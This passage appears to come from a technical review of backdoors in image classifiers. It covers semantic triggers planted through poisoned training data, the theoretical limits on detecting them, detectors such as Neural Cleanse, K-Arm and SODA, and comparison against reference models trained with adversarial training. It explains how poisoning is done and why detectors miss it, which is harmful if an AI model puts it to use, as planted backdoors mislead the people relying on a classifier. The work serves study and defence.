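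The proof concerns a harder task than the evaluator's. It assumes a formula for the correct output on every possible input, which nobody has for photographs, and it counts any deviation as a backdoor, so the ordinary errors of a classifier with 94% accuracy would qualify. The result also concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct. Programs routinely solve large practical 3-SAT problems even though they fail on some instances, and a detector might likewise work on the networks that suppliers actually train.

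Another proposition by Wang and colleagues concerns gradient-based search, in which a program starts from some input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that affects the output most. Let the input be n numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let a be their average. The model always outputs 0, but the correct output is max(0, a − b), where b is some threshold. When a is below b, both outputs are 0 and the gradient is also 0, so the search has no direction to follow. It can find the difference only if it happens to start at an input where a is above b.

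The paper sets b to 1/2 in its proof and claims that the average of an input's numbers has an exponentially small probability of exceeding b. This is an error, because the average exceeds 1/2 half the time. Setting b to 3/4 fixes the proof. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the probability is then at most e^(−n/8) for an input of n numbers. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, this is less than 10^(−166).

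The repaired example shows why the result has little bearing on photographs. An all-white image lies above the threshold, as do very bright snow scenes, so a person might find the difference on the first try. When pixels are drawn uniformly at random, the chance that they form a photograph is negligible, so a feature can have a tiny probability under that distribution and still be common among photographs. Detectors can also start from real images or examine the model's parameters, and trained networks are rarely flat over such large regions.

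Wang and colleagues also connect backdoors with adversarial examples. Consider a fully connected network, suitably scaled, and k inputs that the attacker wants it to misclassify. Suppose that for each of them, a change smaller than ε would make the network output the attacker's label. Then the attacker can get the same labels for the unchanged inputs by altering the weights of a single layer by at most

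ε√k / ρ,

and the outputs on the ordinary data stay the same. Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals entering the layer, which is small when some images look nearly redundant to that layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains an open problem. However, the theorem requires a layer with at least as many inputs as there are images in the combined data. It also covers only the k listed images, so it doesn't guarantee a subtask that works on new images with the same feature.

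Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on defences during training. They assume that the data consist of k separate groups, that there are only two labels, and that the learner chooses each group's label from that group's examples alone. Under these assumptions, for any training set of n images, some attack that adds at most n/k images changes the learned model more often than not. The smallest group has at most n/k images, so adding an equal number of mislabelled images to it can leave the learner without a correct majority there. With 50,000 images in 1,000 groups, 50 additions are enough.

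The theorem guarantees that some group is vulnerable, but it may not be the group the attacker cares about. The assumption about the learner holds for methods such as k-nearest neighbours, but has only some experimental support for neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks fit the theorem imperfectly, since some groups were hard to poison. They also note that it covers only fully automatic defences. People could use a diverse and carefully annotated set of test images to discover an attack, provided they knew which groups to annotate.

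These results do not settle how well a detector works on typical models, especially if the evaluator knows more than the theorems assume. Berta and colleagues often separated clean from poisoned models completely when they knew the training data and the recipe. They showed this experimentally and did not prove that the method will work on other subtasks.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

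None of the studies discussed so far documents a semantic backdoor that an attacker planted in a deployed image classifier. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and Berta and colleagues point out that nobody deployed their models. The federated learning experiments were simulations, and for the car study, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the participants' models one after another on a single server.

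Most of the evidence also comes from small benchmarks. Berta and colleagues worked mostly on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, usually with 14 clean and 14 poisoned models per comparison. Wang and colleagues attacked a classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but they tested the backdoor on 33 photographs of people in Cretan costume and rotated copies of them.

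It is hard to predict how these results would carry over to commercial systems, because larger networks make a subtask easier to plant and larger datasets make it harder.

The lack of a documented case in these studies is only weak evidence that attackers haven't done this. Someone who saw a deployed model mislabel a green car would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, since classifiers also fail on unusual inputs without any attacker. Wang and colleagues cite reports of neural networks that attached racist labels to people from minorities. Even a consistent error would not by itself prove that someone had planted it, because backdoors can also occur naturally, as Tao and colleagues found.

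## Detecting a backdoor in a single delivered model

An evaluator often has only the delivered model and clean images. She has no trusted copy for comparison and no images with the trigger feature, so she has to look for signs of a subtask in the model itself. Most methods for this need access to the model's parameters, and nearly all were designed for pixel-pattern backdoors.

### Reconstructing the trigger

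Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from what a pixel pattern does to a model. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who studied the Southwest aircraft.) If a small white square makes the model label any image "bird", then nobody has to change more than that square to get the answer "bird". Let δ_t be the size of the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to class t, and |T| the size of the attacker's pattern. Then

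δ_t ≤ |T|.

If the pattern is small, δ_t should be far smaller for the target label than for any other class.

To estimate δ_t, the method describes a change by a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (overwrite it), so the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The same mask and pattern must work for all the clean images. For each class t, the program looks for the m and Δ that minimise

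ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over those images, where ℓ is the classification loss for the label t and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. It adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the change still sends more than 99% of the images to t.

A model with ten classes yields ten sizes. The program takes each size's distance from the median size and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. The result is the anomaly index, and the program flags a class if its size is below the median and its index is above 2. Suppose nine classes need changes of size 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88 and 90, while "bird" needs only 16. The median size is 79 and the median distance is 7.5, so the program flags "bird", which has an index of 5.7, but not the next smallest class, which has an index of 1.5.

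The highest index was above 3 in all six networks tested with pixel-pattern backdoors, and below 2 in the matching clean networks. For a 16-pixel white square on traffic signs, the reconstructed trigger had a size of 14.7. But on a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the program also flagged 23 clean classes. Some false alarms are likely with a threshold of 2. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall that far below the median. A clean model with ten classes would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm.

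Neural Cleanse's basic search assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. To find a backdoor limited to one victim class, the program also has to search every ordered pair of classes, which brings the total for N classes to N + N(N − 1) = N² searches. That is 100 for CIFAR-10 and a million for ImageNet. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that Neural Cleanse couldn't finish scanning a model with 23 classes in 15 hours.

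The K-Arm detector gives each candidate two short rounds of searching. After that, it usually continues with the candidate whose trigger is smallest or shrinking fastest, but 30% of the time it picks one at random, so that candidates whose triggers shrink slowly at first can still be searched further. It reports a backdoor if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size.

K-Arm also searches for a trigger in the opposite direction, because a small trigger may only reflect the similarity between two classes. Adding a dog's nose to a picture of a cat may turn "cat" into "dog", and a similarly small change will turn "dog" into "cat". When a backdoor has been planted from one class to another, the reverse usually requires a larger change. On networks from three rounds of TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, this check raised K-Arm's average accuracy from 78% to 89%. The poisoned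 networks in that comparison all had polygon-shaped pixel patterns as triggers.

### Why a green car escapes the search

The inequality δ_t ≤ |T| still holds for a natural feature, but it no longer helps because |T| is large. The white square above covers 16 of an image's 1,024 pixels, while repainting a car whose paint covers a third of the image takes a mask of size about 340. Even a 30% green tint over the whole image has a size of 307, because size is measured by opacity as well as area. In the ten-class example, either trigger would be larger than the changes of 62 to 90 that clean classes needed. The search would find a smaller, ordinary change instead, so the target label wouldn't stand out.

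A natural feature also has no fixed place in the image. Cars differ in position and shape, so a mask that repaints the car in one image can cover the road in another. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that tools of this kind work against reusable patches but struggle when the trigger differs from image to image. Searching one pair of classes at a time helps, because the change no longer has to work on dogs and ships as well as cars, but the problems of size and place remain. A backdoor triggered by lighthouses is even harder to detect, because the trigger is the content of an entire photograph.

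The evaluator also cannot simply allow larger triggers. A change large enough to repaint a car is large enough to draw a bird over it, and even a clean model will then classify the image as a bird.

The researchers who built these detectors didn't claim to cover such cases. Wang, Yao and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that takes effect only when someone adds a trigger to the input. They treat training on a photograph of Obama labelled "Bill Gates" as a different kind of attack. Shen and colleagues leave large triggers, including those used in the composite attack, to future work.

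### Searching among triggers that one can describe

A more recent detector, *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), searches for many kinds of trigger without access to the model's parameters. The evaluator describes a family of possible triggers, such as patches of any shape or distortions of the whole image. The program then looks for the trigger in that family with the highest attack success rate, using only the model's outputs on a few clean images.

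The success rate itself is a poor guide for such a search, because it doesn't change until some image changes its label. Popovic and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth version. For each altered image, let d be the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other class. The program maximises the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−λd)),

which rises when d improves from −0.6 to −0.5, although the predicted label stays the same. It alters the trigger at random and keeps every improvement. Early on, it also accepts some changes for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. It reports a backdoor if the best score exceeds 95%.

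On 2,000 networks from a public competition, this method completely separated clean from poisoned models, with one exception. Some handwritten-digit models had patches as large as 10 by 10 pixels on 28-by-28 images. A patch of that size can turn one digit into another, so the search also found triggers with success rates near 100% in clean models, mostly in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Large natural features cause the same difficulty.

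DeBackdoor, which was tested on eight kinds of attack, appears to be the only single-model detector from 2025 or 2026 whose tests include a natural trigger. But the trigger families that the paper develops in detail (patches, blended patterns, distortions and noise) all alter the image file, and its results on the competition networks cover only patches and blended patterns. An evaluator could add another family, for example by recolouring the main object in each photograph, but she would find only the features she had thought to describe.

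### How SODA works

Sun and colleagues designed SODA to detect semantic backdoors specifically. It examines how the network's neurons contribute to each class, rather than looking for a trigger, and assumes that a subtask makes some neurons contribute to the wrong class. In the experiments, SODA used correctly labelled images equal in number to 5% of the training set (2,500 for CIFAR-10). That is far more than the "few clean images" many evaluators have, but none of the images needs to contain the trigger feature.

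SODA begins by intervening on the neurons of the last layer before the output. For each clean image, it replaces a neuron's value x with

x′ = ax + b,

lets the rest of the network run, and records the raw score y_c for every class c. With a = b = 1, as in the experiments, this raises the neuron's value by one. The neuron's causal attribution to class c is

CA(x, c) = |E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x′)]|,

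where E is the average over the clean images and "do" means that the program sets the value itself. The constant b is there because neurons that serve the subtask may be inactive on clean images. Switching off an inactive neuron changes nothing, but raising its value shows where it leads.

If the neurons feed directly into the class scores, each score is a weighted sum of the neurons' values, so raising one neuron by 1 changes the score by that neuron's weight w. The causal attribution is therefore |w|, whichever image the program uses. In such a network, SODA's search for the target label amounts to comparing the sizes of the final weights.

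To check whether attribution finds the right neurons, Sun and colleagues used the trigger images, which a real evaluator would not have. They identified the neurons that were strongly active only on those images. Attribution from clean images alone picked out 90% of these neurons on average, along with 27% of those strongly active only on clean images.

Next, SODA searches for the target label. Each class has a list of attributions, one for each neuron, and SODA computes the correlation between this list and the average list of the other classes. A correlation near 1 means that the class depends strongly on the same neurons as the others. In the network that classifies an 8 on a blue background as a 3, the correlation was 0.45 for the digit 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine digits. The anomaly index described above is 4.4 for the 3 and 1.5 for the 8, which has the next lowest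 correlation. SODA therefore identifies 3 as the target label. If no class has an abnormally low correlation, SODA classifies the model as free of semantic backdoors.

The last step finds the victim class. SODA feeds the model clean images of each remaining class and looks for a class whose images give the target label an unusually high raw score. In the digit network, the 8s produced an average score of 1.67 for "3", the 5s 1.08 and the 2s 0.24. SODA correctly named the 8, but these figures give the 8 an anomaly index of only 1.6. The program apparently uses a looser limit here or takes the highest score. If several classes stand out, SODA discards those whose resemblance to the target label works in both directions, for the same reason that K-Arm searches both ways.

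### Results on 21 networks

Sun and colleagues ran SODA on the 14 poisoned networks described earlier, which cover six datasets with two subtasks each, and on seven clean ones. SODA flagged all 14 poisoned networks and none of the clean ones, and it identified the correct victim class and target label each time. It took at most three minutes per network. It also correctly judged four more digit networks to be clean, including one trained with only 1% as many images of one digit as of each of the others. When Sun and colleagues tried to hide a subtask from SODA, the only networks it missed had lost most of their main-task accuracy.

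SODA's success depends on which layer it analyzes. In tests on two poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, it also found both backdoors from a layer near the output. It found only one from a middle layer and neither from a layer near the input, where the analysis took almost ten hours.

Sun and colleagues tried several other detectors on the same networks. A convenient summary for comparing them is Youden's J:

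J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned models that a detector flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean models that it calls clean. A perfect detector has J = 1. Guessing gives 0 on average, and so does calling every model clean. The values of J below are calculated from the published verdicts on individual networks.

| Detector | Poisoned networks flagged, of 14 | Correct victim and target named | Clean networks flagged, of 7 | J |
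|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 14 | 14 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ex-Ray, at a probability above 50% | 9 | Not reported | 0 | 0.64 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.14 |
| K-Arm | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.36 |

Leave-one-out measures a neuron's influence by removing it. It performed poorly, which supports the decision to raise the neurons' values instead. Ex-Ray reconstructs a trigger and checks whether the network's internal activations for images with that trigger resemble those for genuine images of the target class. It gave high probabilities to all the poisoned networks for CIFAR-10, traffic signs and clothing, but it couldn't separate clean from poisoned networks on the other three datasets.

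With no pixel pattern to find, K-Arm's search for small triggers probably detected natural similarities between classes, which the check in the opposite direction had failed to exclude. K-Arm reported a backdoor from M to N on both poisoned sign-language networks and from G to H on the clean one. The hand signs in each pair look alike. On the Caltech101 collection, it reported the same pair of classes for the clean network and both poisoned ones.

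SODA's perfect score comes from a small sample. SODA raised no false alarms on seven clean networks, which shows with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below about 35%. It succeeded in all 14 detection attempts, which shows with the same confidence only that its detection rate is above about 81%. Both bounds assume the networks are a random sample, but the researchers chose the subtasks by hand.

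### The retest

Berta and colleagues later tested SODA and other detectors on sets of 28 networks. In each set, half the networks were clean and half were poisoned with images from outside the main task. For each main task, one set was trained normally and two underwent adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images to make a network less sensitive to small changes. The perturbations were limited to 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale in one adversarial set and 8 in the other. The table gives J for each set.

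| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, limit 4 | CIFAR-10, limit 8 | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, limit 4 | Imagenette, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| Ex-Ray, with test images | – | – | – | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| SCALE-UP, with test images | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

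With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, the share of correct verdicts is (J + 1)/2. A J of 0.36 means 19 correct verdicts out of 28, and someone who guessed would do at least that well 4.4% of the time. They would get at least 18 correct (J = 0.29) 9.2% of the time, so values below about 0.36 are indistinguishable from guessing at the usual 5% level. K-Arm's single 0.36 only just reaches that level, and one such value among this many results could easily be luck.

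DFTND compares the change that fools the network on one image with a change that works on many images, because a backdoor should make the two similar. It reports a backdoor only when its score is above 100. The highest score on any CIFAR-10 network was 14.2, so DFTND called every network clean, which is why its results are zeros. The zeros don't show whether poisoned networks scored higher than clean ones.

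SCALE-UP normally inspects single images after deployment. It multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger is present. Since the evaluator has no trigger images, Berta and colleagues combined SCALE-UP's scores for other images into one score for the whole model. They then used the threshold that gave the highest J on the same 28 networks. With a threshold chosen this way, even a score unrelated to the backdoors would reach a J of about 0.2 on average, so most of SCALE-UP's results are not evidence that it works.

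Ex-Ray did no better than guessing on Imagenette. On a more varied set of 50 networks, it scored −0.04 with test images and 0.08 with training images, and K-Arm scored 0.00.

The one clear success is SODA's J of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 networks with the stronger adversarial training, or 23 correct verdicts out of 28. Even a detector this good leaves considerable doubt. Suppose it makes both kinds of error at the same rate and 5% of delivered models are poisoned. The probability that a model is poisoned then rises to about 19% after an alarm and falls to about 1% after a clean verdict. A verdict from a detector with a J of 0.07 would hardly change the evaluator's estimate.

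### Why the two evaluations disagree

The gap between 1.00 and 0.07 is unlikely to be due to chance. Sun and colleagues' collection includes six CIFAR-10 networks, four poisoned and two clean. If SODA's true J on such networks were 0.07, its probability of classifying all six correctly would have been at most 3%.

An obvious difference between the studies is the kind of backdoor. Inputs from outside the main task have no victim class, so SODA can't name a correct pair of victim and target classes, but Berta and colleagues scored only its yes-or-no verdict. According to Sun and colleagues, that verdict depends on finding a target label, which SODA does before it looks for a victim. The missing victim class could still matter indirectly. A network can learn to label green cars "frog" by reusing its neurons for wheels, which changes how the class "frog" depends on them. It may need other neurons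 to label fruit "frog", and the resulting pattern may look less unusual. Neither study tests this explanation, and it can't be the whole one, because SODA reached 0.64 on backdoors of the same kind when the training was adversarial.

SODA's search for an outlier assumes that most classes are clean. Berta and colleagues tested this by poisoning all ten CIFAR-10 classes in each network. Under the stronger adversarial training, J fell from 0.64 with one poisoned class to 0.21 with all ten. Under ordinary training, J was 0.07 with one and 0.14 with ten, and neither value differs from guessing. The assumption explains the drop for adversarially trained networks, but it doesn't explain why SODA failed on ordinary networks with one poisoned class, where the target label should stand out.

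Poor settings are a less likely cause, because Berta and colleagues tried the settings that SODA's inventors recommend for this network design and dataset, and reported the best result. Ex-Ray, which Sun and colleagues had no reason to favour, also did much better on their networks than in the retest, although its retest used Imagenette. This suggests that something about Sun and colleagues' networks makes their backdoors easier to find.

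The networks differ in several ways apart from the missing victim class. Sun and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 networks were five or six percentage points less accurate than the average ordinarily trained network in the retest, so the training must have differed. The retest also used far more poisoned images, adding an entire category of CIFAR-100, with thousands of images, to the target class, while the green-car subtask used a few dozen relabelled photographs.

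Planting the green-car subtask in networks trained with the retest's recipe and then running SODA on them could separate these explanations, but neither study did this. The evidence that SODA finds subtasks with a victim class comes from 14 poisoned networks built by SODA's inventors. If SODA finds no backdoor in an ordinarily trained model, that is almost no evidence that the model lacks a backdoor with a trigger from outside the main task.

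## Detecting a backdoor by comparison with reference models

SODA and the other detectors above examine a delivered model without information about how a clean model would behave. An evaluator who knows the training data and the training recipe can train clean models herself and measure how much the delivered model differs from them. Berta and colleagues developed this approach for semantic backdoors and tested it on the networks that had defeated most of the single-model detectors.

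### Ordering a model as a test

In the proposed scenario, a consumer protection authority checks companies that train models for customers. The authority orders a model anonymously, probably through a subcontractor. It supplies the images and learns or specifies the network design and the whole training recipe. The provider trains the model on its own machines and delivers it, perhaps with a subtask added.

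Training isn't exactly repeatable, so the authority can't check a model by running the recipe once and comparing parameters. A provider can also hide a subtask within the variation between honest runs. The authority therefore has to learn how much honest models differ from each other and how much more a poisoned model differs from them.

### From two models to a verdict

The procedure has six steps.

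1. The authority trains 14 clean models, which differ only in their random seeds, and 14 poisoned models with subtasks of its own choosing. Together they form the reference pool.
2. It chooses a set of input images and runs two models on each of them.
3. For each image, it takes the two lists of raw class scores, z₁ and z₂, before the network normalises them into probabilities, and computes their cosine distance, 1 − ⟨z₁, z₂⟩ / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖).
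4. It combines the distances for all the images into a single distance between the two models. Berta and colleagues tried the average, the median, the maximum and the standard deviation, and settled on the standard deviation.
5. A model's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool. A clean reference model is not compared with itself.
6. The authority picks the threshold that best separates its own clean and poisoned models, as measured by Youden's J. If a range of thresholds does equally well, it takes the midpoint. It judges the delivered model poisoned if its score is above the threshold.

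As an invented example, suppose a classifier has the classes car, bird and dog. For one image, clean model A gives the raw scores (4, 1, 0) and the suspect gives (1, 4, 0). The inner product ⟨z₁, z₂⟩ is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, each score vector has length √17, and the distance is 1 − 8/17 = 0.53. If the suspect had given (8, 2, 0), the distance would have been 0, because the cosine depends only on the proportions of the scores.

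The suspect and A nearly agree on three other images, with distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. The standard deviation of the four distances is 0.22. The same calculation for the other pairs gives this table, again with invented numbers.

| | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Score (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model A | – | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.050 |
| Clean model B | 0.04 | – | 0.05 | 0.045 |
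| Clean model C | 0.06 | 0.05 | – | 0.055 |
| Suspect | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.220 |

If the authority's poisoned models score 0.15 and 0.26, any threshold between 0.055 and 0.15 separates the clean models in the pool from the poisoned ones. Using the midpoint, about 0.10, as the threshold, the authority judges the suspect poisoned.

The standard deviation is an odd choice for a distance, since two models that disagreed by the same amount on every image would get a distance of zero. It probably works because a subtask makes a model disagree with clean models a lot on a few images and hardly at all on the rest.

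### The poisoned reference models

For each poisoned CIFAR-10 model, Berta and colleagues picked a target class at random and added a whole CIFAR-100 category to it, such as fruit and vegetables. This added 2,500 training images to the class's usual 5,000. For Imagenette they added one random class from the full ImageNet collection. The ResNet18 models reached 94% accuracy and a 90% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, and 90% for both on Imagenette.

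Berta and colleagues attacked only one class per model because they expected this to be the hardest case. They confirmed this in a further test where they poisoned all ten classes, and the method separated clean from poisoned models perfectly with every set of inputs except random noise.

Each of the 28 models was then tested as the suspect, with the threshold calculated from the other 27. The authority doesn't have to guess the provider's subtask, because a model's score depends only on the clean models. The poisoned models are used only to set the threshold.

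### Adversarial training

Berta and colleagues advise the authority to order a model with adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within a fixed limit ε:

minimise over θ: Σ over (x, y) in D of max ℓ(f(x̂, θ), y), where no pixel value of x̂ differs from x by more than ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the method in this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using an attack to find the inner maximum. Starting from the image, the program repeatedly moves every pixel value one small step in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls it back whenever it passes the limit. It then updates the network on the altered image with the correct label. If the limit ε is 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, a pixel value of 100 can end up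 anywhere from 92 to 108. Berta and colleagues used ten attack steps per image for this limit and three for a limit of 4.

The attack isn't guaranteed to find the maximum loss. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, it reached very similar losses each time, so versions of the image with much higher loss are probably rare.

Each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly four times as much computation with three steps and eleven times as much with ten. Ordinary accuracy usually falls as well. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a modest loss as a common trade-off, but the loss was larger for Berta and colleagues' models with all ten classes poisoned. With the limit of 8, their accuracy was 80% instead of 93%, and attack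 success was 70% instead of 86%. An authority can accept these losses because nobody will deploy the model it orders.

One plausible reason why adversarial training might make the comparison easier is that it makes clean models more alike, so that a poisoned one stands out. On CIFAR-10, *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that separately trained networks ignore more of the same changes to an image after adversarial training, even when their designs differ. But in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found that such models agreed less on the labels of ordinary images as the limit on the image changes used in training rose. Agreement increased only on artificial images, made by altering a picture until one model's inner representation of it matched that of a picture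 from another class. They traced the disagreement on ordinary images to the final layer, which produces the raw scores that Berta and colleagues compare.

The other reason concerns images produced from the model itself. Suppose a program alters an image until a classifier labels it "horse" with high confidence. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) explains that the changes tend to be imperceptible and meaningless if the classifier is an ordinary one. Visible features of a horse appear if it was adversarially trained. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) uses this property to draw pictures using only a classifier. If the model has also learned to label fruit "horse", the same process may draw fruit.

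### Generating images from the suspect model

The authority has no trigger images, so Berta and colleagues try to extract some from the suspect model. They look for inputs that the model assigns to a class with high confidence but that are unlike the class's ordinary members.

The search starts with a training image, say of a horse. Let h be its feature representation, meaning the signals in the layer just before the raw scores. The program looks for another representation ĥ that minimises

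γ · cos(h, ĥ) − p(horse | ĥ),

where cos is the cosine similarity, p is the probability that the model would give to "horse", and γ is 0.1. The first term moves ĥ away from the ordinary horse and the second keeps it inside the class.

A representation is a list of numbers, so the program then has to find a picture that produces it. A second network generates the picture, and the program adjusts that network's parameters, rather than the pixels themselves, for 1,000 steps to bring the picture's representation close to ĥ while the suspect still classifies it as "horse". The generating network's design tends to make the pictures realistic. Berta and colleagues make ten pictures for each class and discard any to which the suspect gives a probability below 0.5.

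In one adversarially trained model, the target label was "horse" and the trigger images were fruit and vegetables. The pictures generated for "horse" looked like fruit. The clean reference models had never learned to classify fruit as "horse", so their raw scores for these pictures were very different from the suspect model's. The pictures also give an evaluator a clue to the trigger feature.

### Results

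The table gives J for five sets of inputs. "Generated" images are those just described, and "perturbed" images are test images altered by an attack with a looser limit than the one used in training. All rows use the cosine distance of raw scores and the standard deviation.

| Task and network | Training | Generated | Perturbed | Test | Training images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
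| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| | Limit 4 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| | Limit 8 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Imagenette, ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| | Limit 4 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| | Limit 8 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Ordinary | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
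| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Ordinary | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds), ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| VGGFace2 (100 people), ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.43 |

On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, ordinary test images were enough to classify all 28 models correctly, even though none of the images has the trigger feature. The subtask must therefore change the raw scores for ordinary horses and ships, even where the predicted label stays the same. It is unknown whether a few dozen relabelled green cars would change the scores as much. With 28 models, a J of 1.00 supports a true value of at least 0.80 at 95% confidence.

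The evidence for adversarial training is weaker than the advice suggests. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised J with test images from 0.86 to 1.00, which is 28 correct verdicts instead of 26, but on Imagenette the gain disappeared at the higher limit. J with generated images hardly changed. From the results of Klabunde and colleagues, one would expect adversarial training to help more with artificial images than with ordinary ones. The opposite happened, so neither of the two explanations accounts well for these figures.

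Detection was harder on faces and dog breeds. On VGGFace2, training images gave the best result, 0.71, and generated images did no better than guessing. On Imagewoof, training images were among the worst and perturbed test images were the best. Berta and colleagues suggest that the lack of adversarial training may explain why generated images failed on faces, but they did not test this. They argue that the weak results matter little because the authority chooses the task, the network and the inputs. The authority can try every set of inputs on its own pool before it judges a suspect, but picking the best of five results on 28 models makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

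The same caution applies to the main settings, because Berta and colleagues chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation from the results of comparing 100 combinations of input set, distance and aggregation on four of the pools in the table. The last five rows are a fairer test, since these pools weren't used to make that choice. With test images, the method worked well on new network designs (0.86 to 1.00) but poorly on new datasets (0.43 and 0.50).

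The pool of reference models may matter more than the exact distance used. When Berta and colleagues replaced their distance with ModelDiff, an older measure that compares how two models react to perturbed images, J on the three CIFAR-10 ResNet18 pools was still 0.79, 1.00 and 0.86. On Imagenette it was lower, between 0.29 and 0.79. The pool also doesn't have to be large. Berta and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 poisoned Imagenette models, set 20 aside as suspects, and drew 500 random pools of each size from the rest. Adding more models brought no significant gain beyond the smallest pools.

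A harder test mixed ordinary poisoned models with poisoned models that their provider had trained to resemble a clean model. On 25 clean and 25 poisoned suspects, generated images gave an average J of 0.68 with pools of 28 models and a J of 0.72 with a pool of 180. Test images gave only 0.39 and 0.48. This difference is the main argument for generated images, since test images usually did at least as well on the simpler pools.

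### Comparison with classifiers of models

Earlier researchers also trained pools of clean and poisoned models, but they used them to train a meta-classifier, a second classifier that tells the two kinds apart. This approach takes many more models.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained about 2,000 networks for most of their datasets, half of them with a pixel-pattern backdoor. They then optimised up to ten artificial images together with a small classifier that predicts whether a network is poisoned from its raw scores for these images. On CIFAR-10 they used 800 networks for training and 200 for testing, and the area under the curve (AUC) was close to 1. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random poisoned network a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Once the images exist, checking a network takes about 20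 milliseconds.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes a similar detector trained on 2,048 clean and 2,048 poisoned models, although 256 models in total were enough for good results. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.92 for small patches and 0.95 for faint patterns over the whole image. The evaluator needs far less knowledge than Berta and colleagues assume. She had only 2% as many images as the original training set, and her own CIFAR-10 models reached only 39% accuracy, but they were still useful as examples for training the detector. A version trained on clean models alone did much worse, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.74.

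*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bases its meta-classifier on which neurons are active together. In poisoned networks, Zheng and colleagues found strong links between neurons near the input and neurons near the output, which they interpret as a shortcut from the trigger to the wrong label. Berta and colleagues say that this method and Kolouri and colleagues' method each need over 1,000 models. That figure is too high for some of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, which used sets of 120 to 140 models, including the test models, and classified 84% to 93% of the test models correctly.

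All three detectors learned from triggers added to the image. Layers near the input can recognise a small patch, but probably not fruit, so a semantic subtask may not produce the shortcut that Zheng and colleagues look for. When Berta and colleagues trained Kolouri and colleagues' detector on their mixed pool of 180 models, J was only 0.28. Berta and colleagues note that the detector assumes the same trigger pattern in training and test models. Kolouri and colleagues had tested it on patterns it had not seen, but these were small patches like the ones in training. The detector was also designed for a pool far larger than 180, so the comparison mainly shows that it is a poor choice for an authority with few models.

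### Costs and limits

Berta and colleagues estimate that the method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. This is consistent with training 28 models at four times the usual computation each, which equals 112 ordinary training runs. With ten attack steps, the total would be about 300. A customer with the resources for this could train her own model instead of using a provider. The method therefore makes sense mainly for an authority that acts on behalf of many customers, since it can train the pool once and then test any number of providers with the same threshold.

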